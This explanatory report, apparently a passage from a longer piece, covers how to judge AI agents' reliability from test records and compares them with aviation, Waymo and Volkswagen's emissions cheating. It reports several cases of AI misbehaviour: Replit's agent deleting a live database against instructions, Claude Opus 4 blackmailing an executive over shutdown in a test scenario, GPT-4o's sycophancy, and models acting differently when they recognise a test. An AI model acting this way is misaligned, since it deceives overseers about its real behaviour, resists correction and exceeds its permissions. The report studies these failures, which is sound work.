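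The prompt robustness score is an agent's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. On GAIA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.69, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Its accuracy with the original wording was 46.7%, so the paraphrases reduced it to about 32%. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better, scoring 0.88, but its accuracy still fell by about an eighth when the instructions were reworded.

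Rewording the request did less damage on the airline tasks, where GPT-5.5 got a perfect score. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent can do only a few things, so a slightly different reading of the request still leads to the same booking change. On GAIA, a slightly different reading may lead to a different web search and then to a different answer. If they are right, a company that tests an agent on narrow tasks will underestimate how much wording matters once the agent has more freedom.

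An agent can get a perfect score even when wording affects its results, because the measure compares averages. Suppose paraphrasing 100 tasks turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes. Accuracy stays the same and the agent scores 1, but 20 users would have got a different result with the other wording. The study called for five paraphrases of each task, so someone could count these reversals, and the count would be closer to what users want to know.

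### Whether agents recognise their own failures

An inconsistent agent would do less harm if it could recognize its own mistakes. Calibration measures whether its stated confidence matches its success rate overall. If it is well calibrated, tasks it rates at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

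An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) across all tasks.

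Calibration has improved clearly in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination has improved only somewhat on the airline tasks and has stagnated on GAIA. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79 for calibration, up from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its discrimination score fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Users of the newer model would get a more accurate idea of how often it succeeds overall, but less help in spotting wrong answers.

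On the airline tasks, most agents' confidence ratings were no better than chance at showing which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly. Better training might make the ratings more accurate, but the team asked for them only after the agent had finished. A low rating at that point can prompt someone to check the work, but it comes too late to stop the agent from cancelling the wrong flight.

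### Broken rules

The judging model checked whether the airline agents changed bookings without permission, skipped identity checks, gave in to customers who wanted exceptions, exposed other people's data or got amounts of money wrong. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity. GPT-5.5 broke a rule on 6.4% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Its safety score is therefore 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.96. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide the disasters of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. The safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. An agent that does mild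 harm on 4% of tasks scores the same as one that does severe harm on 1%, though many companies would much prefer the first agent.

### How much agents have improved

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy produced only small improvements in reliability. On GAIA, for example, accuracy rose from 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

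Scores on such different scales are hard to compare, so a fairer measure is how much of the remaining shortfall each model removed. Gemini 3.1 Pro halved its predecessor's error rate but closed only about 18% of the gap to a perfect reliability score of 1. Google's smaller models improved more. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, errors on GAIA fell by about 61% and the reliability gap by about 38%. Reliability lagged in both cases, but "small" seems too harsh a description of the smaller models' reliability gain. Robustness also makes up a third of the score and was already close to its maximum for many agents, which leaves less room for the total to rise.

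The conclusion held after one update to the study. *New Paper*, the team's announcement of the earlier draft, reported modest gains across 14 models. The final version added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The study does not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so it cannot show whether developers have made more progress since spring 2026.

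The two benchmarks are also a narrow sample of what people ask agents to do. The team ran each model with one set of supporting software per benchmark, and different software might make the same model steadier. The model that judged violations can make mistakes. The team removed as much randomness as possible, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be with settings that maximise accuracy.

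Faults in the tests can also look like faults in the agents. Agents appeared much better calibrated on the 26 corrected airline tasks than on the full set, where errors in the answer keys had caused confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. On GAIA, the team found that agents could reach the answers in a stored file or on websites that had copied them, and it blocked this access before publishing the final results. It also fixed a problem with a missing component that had made agents fail every task involving one type of spreadsheet.

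Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures would have given warning of several real failures, including one in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. That is plausible, since testers might catch an agent that ignores a rule under some wordings by rephrasing the rule. But the researchers matched the measures to the failures afterwards, when it is much easier to choose the right test, and did not run them on the products involved.

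### Long conversations

Most of these tests start a new conversation each time, but many users carry on one conversation for hours. A chatbot normally bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so a mistake in its second reply becomes part of the text it uses to write the third.

Microsoft had an early warning of this in February 2023, when it added a chatbot, internally called Sydney, to its search engine Bing. In long conversations the chatbot became hostile, claimed to have feelings, and tried to persuade one user that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting each session to five replies. Rabanser and colleagues see the limit as an implicit admission that the chatbot became less reliable as conversations went on.

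Even short, ordinary conversations can make models less reliable. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could usually solve from a single complete instruction and had a simulated user reveal the details over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. When the researchers put the same details into one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instruction, so most of the drop came from spreading the details over several messages. Models tended to guess before they had all the details and then stick to the guess.

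Laban and colleagues also measured a model's best results separately from how much its results varied between attempts. The best results fell only slightly, but the variation more than doubled. This fits the Princeton finding that ability and consistency don't always change together. The models dated from early 2025 or before and a program played the user, so the figures may overstate the problem for people talking to current models. Users can also partly avoid the problem by starting a new conversation with all the details in the first message.

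Safeguards can weaken in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's protections for people in distress could become less reliable in long conversations. A record built from single questions therefore doesn't show how reliable a chatbot will be for someone who talks to it every evening.

### When the model behind a service changes

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, agreeing with them and praising them regardless of merit. According to OpenAI, it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

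OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the influence of the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

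The product kept the same name throughout, but a user who had relied on GPT-4o for months had good evidence about the old model and much weaker evidence about the one that replaced it overnight. A high user rating would not have helped her spot the problem, since many people like being agreed with. She was like a passenger whose airline replaces its pilots between flights, except that new pilots would need the same licence as the old ones.

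Updates can also make a model worse at some things. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on identical tasks, with the same tools, instructions and visible settings. The newer model passed a smaller share of the tasks and was less reliable on repeated attempts. Toloka sells testing services, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but it does not claim that GPT-5.6 is worse in general. It also ran the two models at different times and could not tell whether OpenAI had made hidden changes in between. That uncertainty makes it harder to keep a record of a service that someone else controls.

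An update can hurt some users even when average accuracy improves. Suppose an old model solves 80 of a company's 100 regular tasks and its replacement solves 85. The new model may have gained five tasks and lost none, or it may have gained 15 and lost ten. The published accuracy figures look the same in both cases. But in the second case, ten tasks that employees had learned to leave to the model now fail, and the employees have no reason to start checking those tasks again.

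The old record still has some value, because a new model from the same developer probably shares much of its training with the old one, and the record shows which tasks to try first. But the new model still needs its own record. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations rerun reliability tests after every update and after changes to the instructions or software around the model, since even a small change to the prompt can alter what an agent does. They compare this with the reviews that aviation requires when a certified system changes.

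Retesting depends on knowing that something has changed. A business that can stay on a fixed version of a model can compare it with the replacement before switching, but someone using a chatbot on her phone usually gets whatever version the company is running that day. She has to rely on the company to test updates and reverse the bad ones. OpenAI reversed its GPT-4o update within days, partly because the flattery was easy to notice and many users complained. A change that made the model slightly worse at adding up refunds could have lasted much longer.

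## How much testing would show that failures are rare

A company that reruns its tests after every update still has to decide how many tests are enough. If an agent gets one refund in ten wrong, a tester will probably see a mistake within the first 30 attempts. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 refunds probably won't appear in a test of 1,000, and it would happen about once a day at a company that handles 10,000 refunds a day.

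### The rule of three

If a system completes n independent tasks without failing, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996. A system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing n tasks in a row without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for a small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n. To show that an agent fails on at most 1 task in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. An agent that failed exactly that often would pass such a test only 5% of the time. One failure during the test raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000, and two failures raise it to about 63,000.

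Completing all 30,000 test tasks without a failure sets an upper limit on an agent's failure rate but doesn't estimate it. A perfect agent would always do this, but one that fails on average once in 20,000 tasks would also do it 22% of the time.

AI companies can run tests faster than carmakers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Checking the results is often harder than running the tests. A person who spends two minutes checking each of 30,000 refunds would need 1,000 hours. Developers often use another model as the judge, but if it wrongly reports a failure on one task in 1,000, it would raise about 30 false alarms across those refunds. A judge that misses real failures could also make a bad agent look reliable.

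The trials must also be independent. Running the same 100 tasks 300 times each gives 30,000 results, but an agent that handles those 100 well may still fail on a new one. The Princeton team's airline test had 26 tasks and five runs of each. Passing all 130 runs would have shown a failure rate below about 2.3% if every run were independent, but only below about 11% if just the 26 different tasks count. The test, which the team designed to compare agents, could not have shown that failures were rare.

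### Why aviation does not rely on testing alone

Aviation regulators want each type of catastrophic system failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure to show this by testing. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), uses an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies of a system that just met this target ran continuously, the first failure would appear after 114 years on average.

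Engineers can try to shorten the test by recording how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extending the trend. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if this trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

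Redundancy helps much more, at least with hardware. Suppose three computers vote on every calculation and each is wrong once in a million. If their failures are independent, two will be wrong on the same calculation only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for parts that wear out, if the computers sit in separate boxes with separate power supplies. But three copies of the same program contain the same bugs, and even separate teams of programmers tend to make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program were each given a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

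AI agents have a similar problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. A company that uses one copy of a model to check another therefore can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail. Likewise, running an agent five times and taking the most common answer may help less than it would if the runs failed independently.

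Because nobody can measure such low failure rates before an aircraft enters service, regulators rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed and built it. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data such as how quickly developers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that engineers should design life-critical systems so that others can check them mathematically, partly by limiting how many components interact.

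That approach needs a specification to check the software against. Butler and Finelli say that, strictly speaking, software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that it seems to fail at random only because its inputs vary. A language model has no specification of this kind. Its developers can describe how they want it to behave, but nobody can prove from its billions of numbers that it will behave that way.

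People in aviation also keep learning about hazards after an aircraft enters service. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA. These events are much more common than crashes, so reports of them can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that we can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. A modest level would be enough for many AI products. A travel company, for example, doesn't need to show that its assistant spoils fewer than one booking in a billion. It could probably afford to test 30,000 bookings, though it would still have to decide which ones to test.

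### A failure rate belongs to a mix of conditions

Suppose 98% of the requests a chatbot receives are ordinary, and it fails on 0.1% of them. The other 2% come in long conversations, and it fails on 5% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%. The company that makes the chatbot could truthfully advertise that figure, but someone who has only long conversations would face a failure rate of 5%, about 25 times as high.

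The overall rate can also change while the system stays the same. If long conversations grow from 2% to 10% of use, perhaps because people start using the chatbot for company, the rate roughly triples to 0.6%.

A random sample may not reveal the problem. Only about 20 of 1,000 requests would come from long conversations, and if 5% of long conversations fail, there is a 36% chance that none of those 20 would (0.95^20). It would be better to test long conversations separately. At the same 5% failure rate, a tester who tried 100 of them would almost certainly see a failure. If she tried 300 and saw none, that would show the rate was below about 1%. She can then combine the rates for long conversations and other requests to estimate the failure rate for any mix of use, including a single customer's.

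Pan and colleagues recommend a version of this that they call accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause trouble, such as broken tools or malicious web pages. This finds faults faster than random sampling. But an agent's failure rate in these tests is not its failure rate in ordinary use, because such conditions are more common in the tests.

### The record of driverless cars

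Driverless cars are the best case for judging AI by its record, because cars log their miles and people mostly agree on what counts as a serious crash. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher than this, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

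Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now covered almost the smaller distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is still little evidence about deaths, since at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in only about three fatal crashes over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The company instead counts less severe crashes, which happen often enough to compare.

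The counts in this table follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals, calculated from those counts by a standard method, account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the figure for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
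| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reports 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The smallest reduction in injury crashes was 48%, for front-to-rear collisions.

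Waymo's figures for individual cities are stronger evidence where it has driven more miles. It reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had a 15% chance of having none.

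The human figure takes more work to calculate than the Waymo one. Waymo starts with police records and official mileage for the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because drivers don't report all their crashes, it also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the police records. Waymo announced in September 2026 that the data were "unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, and the number of crashes avoided would be about 510. The cars would still look much safer than human drivers, but the 841 figure is less certain than the announcement suggests.

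The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, has checked an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers read the federal crash reports, removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

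The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The IIHS had to judge which crashes people would have reported, and a stricter or looser judgement would have changed the numbers.

According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some other critics argue that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes distracted people and old cars. On this view, Waymo's results may largely show that automatic emergency braking works. A study by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re partly answers this objection, since it compared Waymo with people driving the newest cars and still found about 90% fewer injury claims. But the study isn't independent, and Waymo acknowledges that nobody has good data on the miles that sober, attentive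 drivers cover. Waymo also can't yet adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that summary figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae also counts 797 crashes involving Waymo's vehicles in six months of federal reports. Many were trivial, since about 41% of the reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Koopman's complaint is still fair, because a city that has to clear stalled taxis out of the way of fire engines cares about failures that don't injure anyone.

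None of these objections seems enough to explain a reduction in injuries of around 80%, especially since the IIHS reached a similar figure with a different method. The evidence comes from taxis on city streets in places with little snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars kept to roads mapped in advance. Within those limits, the record gives people a good reason to ride in these taxis.

### What general-purpose models lack

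Waymo's record is useful because others collected much of the data needed to assess it. A federal order requires driverless car companies to report crashes, and police forces and transport departments had long kept records of crashes involving human drivers. Even so, the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies don't have to report their mileage and only Waymo had published its mileage.

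| What a record needs | Waymo's taxis | A general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A clear failure | A crash, an injury or an airbag deployment | Depends on the task, and users may not notice |
| A measure of use | Miles | No agreed unit, and little public data |
| Reporting | Companies must report crashes | Mostly voluntary |
| A human comparison | Police records and mileage | Seldom available for the same task |
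| Limited conditions | Streets in chosen cities | Almost any request in any setting |

A failure rate depends on how much a system is used, which is easy to overlook. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 on which cars under test in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 of these, the most of the four companies, but only 0.083 for every 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58, but its rate was seven times as high. Lists of AI incidents don't account for use either, so the most popular chatbot will probably have the most reported failures, even if it is the safest. Pan and colleagues argue that such lists can help people find the causes of failures but can't show how often failures happen. Estimating a failure rate for agents would require logs of how many hours they worked or how many times they used a tool.

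When failures come in clusters, it can be harder to tell whether their rate has changed. In the same data, Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer tell the improvement from chance. An AI system's failures may cluster much more tightly, because one faulty update can affect every user at once.

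Pan and colleagues also hold that evidence expires when the model, its data or its tools change. Applied strictly, this rule would undermine some of Waymo's record too, since the company has changed its software during the years covered and is now moving it to a new type of car. Waymo puts a specialist in the new cars before letting them drive alone. The miles already driven are still relevant because the streets and the job remain the same. With a chatbot, however, the developer may replace the model just as users start giving it different work.

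### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A model that behaves well in a small trial may still give out dangerous information once it has answered billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) proposes a way to forecast such failures without testing at that scale, by measuring how close the model comes to them during the trial.

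Because answers to the same prompt vary, a model may almost always refuse to explain how to make a dangerous chemical but have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They can calculate it for a specific harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities that the model computes for each token in that answer, even if they never see the model give it.

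They then look at how the highest probability rises as they try more prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

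The method made useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. In their experiments on dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. So if the forecast is 1 in 10,000, the true risk could easily be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Such forecasts are accurate enough for a developer to see that a model needs more work before release, but too rough for a customer to judge which of two similar products is safer.

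A forecast also depends on the test prompts resembling those that users will write, and on the model not behaving differently because it recognises a test. Someone has to name the behaviour in advance, so OpenAI could not have used the method to predict the flattery of its GPT-4o update unless it had thought to measure flattery. Real requests can also outnumber test prompts by much more than the researchers tried, since a billion requests are a million times as many as a test of 1,000.

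### Stricter standards and shorter tasks

A user can also accept that a system will sometimes fail and ask which tasks it does reliably enough. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an agent. It fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of completing a task from the time people need for it. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Its 80% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

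In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Somebody who could accept failure half the time might have given it tasks that took most of a working day, while somebody who needed it to succeed four times out of five would have had to keep to tasks of less than half an hour. The required success rate could also change which model looked better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Claude, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

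These estimates were uncertain. The 95% interval for Claude's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, so a five-minute difference between the 80% horizons may be noise. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but even a large increase in the 50% horizon may still limit a user to fairly short tasks if failure has serious consequences.

Many businesses would want a success rate above 80%. METR's curve assumes that the odds of success fall by the same proportion each time the length of the task doubles. If Claude's curve held at higher success rates, its horizon would be about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. The seven-second figure is not a credible measurement, because at that level a few faulty tasks could account for most of the failures.

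METR's original set had about 170 tasks of all lengths. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 successes without a failure, each on a different half-hour task, to show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of that length. The tasks would also have to resemble the work the agent is meant to do. An airline that wanted an agent to deal with angry passengers would learn little from its results on 300 software problems.

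## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. During a test, the software kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, within the legal limit. On the road, it allowed emissions that the American regulator estimated at up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

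More tests of the same kind would not have exposed it. A laboratory could have run the official test 30,000 times without a failure and concluded, by the rule of three, that the cars failed less than once in 10,000 tests. That would have been true, but it would not have shown how much the cars emitted on the road.

In 2014, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that two Volkswagen diesels that had passed laboratory tests far exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. Using portable equipment fitted to the cars, they measured emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit from one and 5 to 20 times from the other. A BMW diesel tested the same way mostly stayed within the limit. The measurements could not show why the Volkswagens did so badly, but they gave regulators a reason to keep investigating,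 and in September 2015 the company admitted cheating on the tests.

The US Environmental Protection Agency then told carmakers that it might also test their cars in normal driving conditions. The European Union was already developing a road test, which it required for new models from September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, so the rules allowed a gap between test and use but limited its size.

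### What carries over to AI

A language model could likewise do well in its developer's tests and worse with the public. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions the test or acts on it. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even an honestly run test can mislead people, as Volkswagen's did, and a larger test of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

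The main difference is intention. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI model can learn to distinguish tests from real use during training even if its developer never intended it to cheat. The model learns from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and developers then train it on large numbers of artificial exercises and reward the answers that score well.

There is some evidence that training has this effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares three stages in the training of OLMo 3, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model mentioned tests in its reasoning about equally often after the first two stages, but much more often after the last, which rewarded answers that a program could check. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i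 and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar change reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model and its tests). During training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80%.

An investigator with access to Volkswagen's software could find the code that recognised a test, but a language model contains no such code to read. Volkswagen's software also detected tests reliably and always made the car cleaner during them, whereas models often guess wrongly about whether they are being tested and may behave better or worse as a result. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, but a developer whose model learned by accident to behave differently under test has not committed that kind of fraud. The developer would have much less of an excuse if it knew about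 the difference and published only the test result.

### How much recognition could distort a result

Suppose a model treats 80% of test conversations and 20% of real ones as likely tests. It gives harmful advice in 1% of the conversations it treats as likely tests and in 5% of the others. Testers will find harmful advice in 1.8% of conversations (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%), but users will get it in 4.2%.

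The 2.4-percentage-point gap is the 60-point difference in how often the model suspects a test, multiplied by the 4-point difference that suspicion makes to its behaviour. If the model cannot tell tests from real use, or behaves the same in both, the gap disappears. If it behaves worse when it suspects a test, the gap reverses, and the test makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Researchers therefore need to know whether a model can recognise a test, and whether and how this changes its behaviour.

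The example also holds only if testers and users ask for the same things in the same settings. When they don't, test results can be a poor guide to behaviour in use, even if the model does not detect that it is being tested.

### Whether models can recognise a test

When asked, the most capable models can usually tell a test from real use. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models in the study from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

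These scores show how well models can recognise a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, since a model that fails to recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. They could not check whether the models answered honestly. The real conversations in their study came from public collections, which probably differ from what any one company's users write.

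Smaller open models do less well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on a similar task with 500 conversations, and 24 beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added about 0.07.

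Much of this apparent awareness was sensitivity to format. Tests often look like exam papers, so a model can do well by sorting conversations by format without recognising their purpose. Nayan and colleagues separated format from purpose with a set of prompts in which some real requests looked like test questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and two models that had scored 0.68 and 0.64 fell to about 0.5. A model that relies on format might treat a student's homework as a test and miss a test that a researcher had carefully written to look like ordinary use.

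A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to study when the model doesn't mention it. System cards commonly report how often a model's reasoning refers to a test, and according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), recent cards record lower rates than those for earlier models. One of the paper's examples suggests that a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less awareness. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which compared the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, although the share in which it mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

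The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. It concludes that developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The studies of test recognition give good support to the first part of this warning, but the conclusion also depends on how models act when they recognise a test.

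### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best-known evidence that models can behave differently when they take a situation to be a test comes from Anthropic. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

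The difference is large, but it doesn't show that the belief caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not control which runs treated the scenario as real. Something else in the reasoning may have led the model both to call the scenario a test and to refrain from blackmail. The scenario was also fictional in every run, so 55.1% is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail someone in a real company.

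Researchers can better isolate the effect of test awareness by telling a model that it is being tested and changing nothing else. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models, in English and five Indian languages. Each model was given 199 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones, preceded by different notes. On average, a note announcing a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points and refusals of harmless ones by 3.9. Refusals of harmful requests rose for every model in every language. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, similarly reports that telling models about the test greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.

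A model that reads such a note has not recognised anything by itself, and the note may work partly as a reminder to be careful. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, a note saying that the AI safety team would check answers against company policy did not mention a test, but it raised refusals of harmful requests by 7.1 points. A note saying that the company logged answers to improve its product raised them by only 2.5. An employee might also follow the rules more closely after an email about them, whether or not she thought anyone was testing her.

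Another method is to change the numbers inside a model as it runs. Feng and colleagues looked for the internal units whose activity differed most when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. Holding 5,000 of these units at their ordinary level almost stopped such remarks, and it made one model, QwQ-32B, refuse harmful requests less often. This is weak evidence that suspicion of a test makes a model cautious, because refusals fell even in runs where the model would not have mentioned a test, and the remarks themselves accounted for only 4–10% of the fall. About half of the fall came from a part of the same units' output that pushes the model directly towards refusing. Earlier experiments that adjusted a model's awareness of being tested and saw its safety change may therefore have altered its caution by accident.

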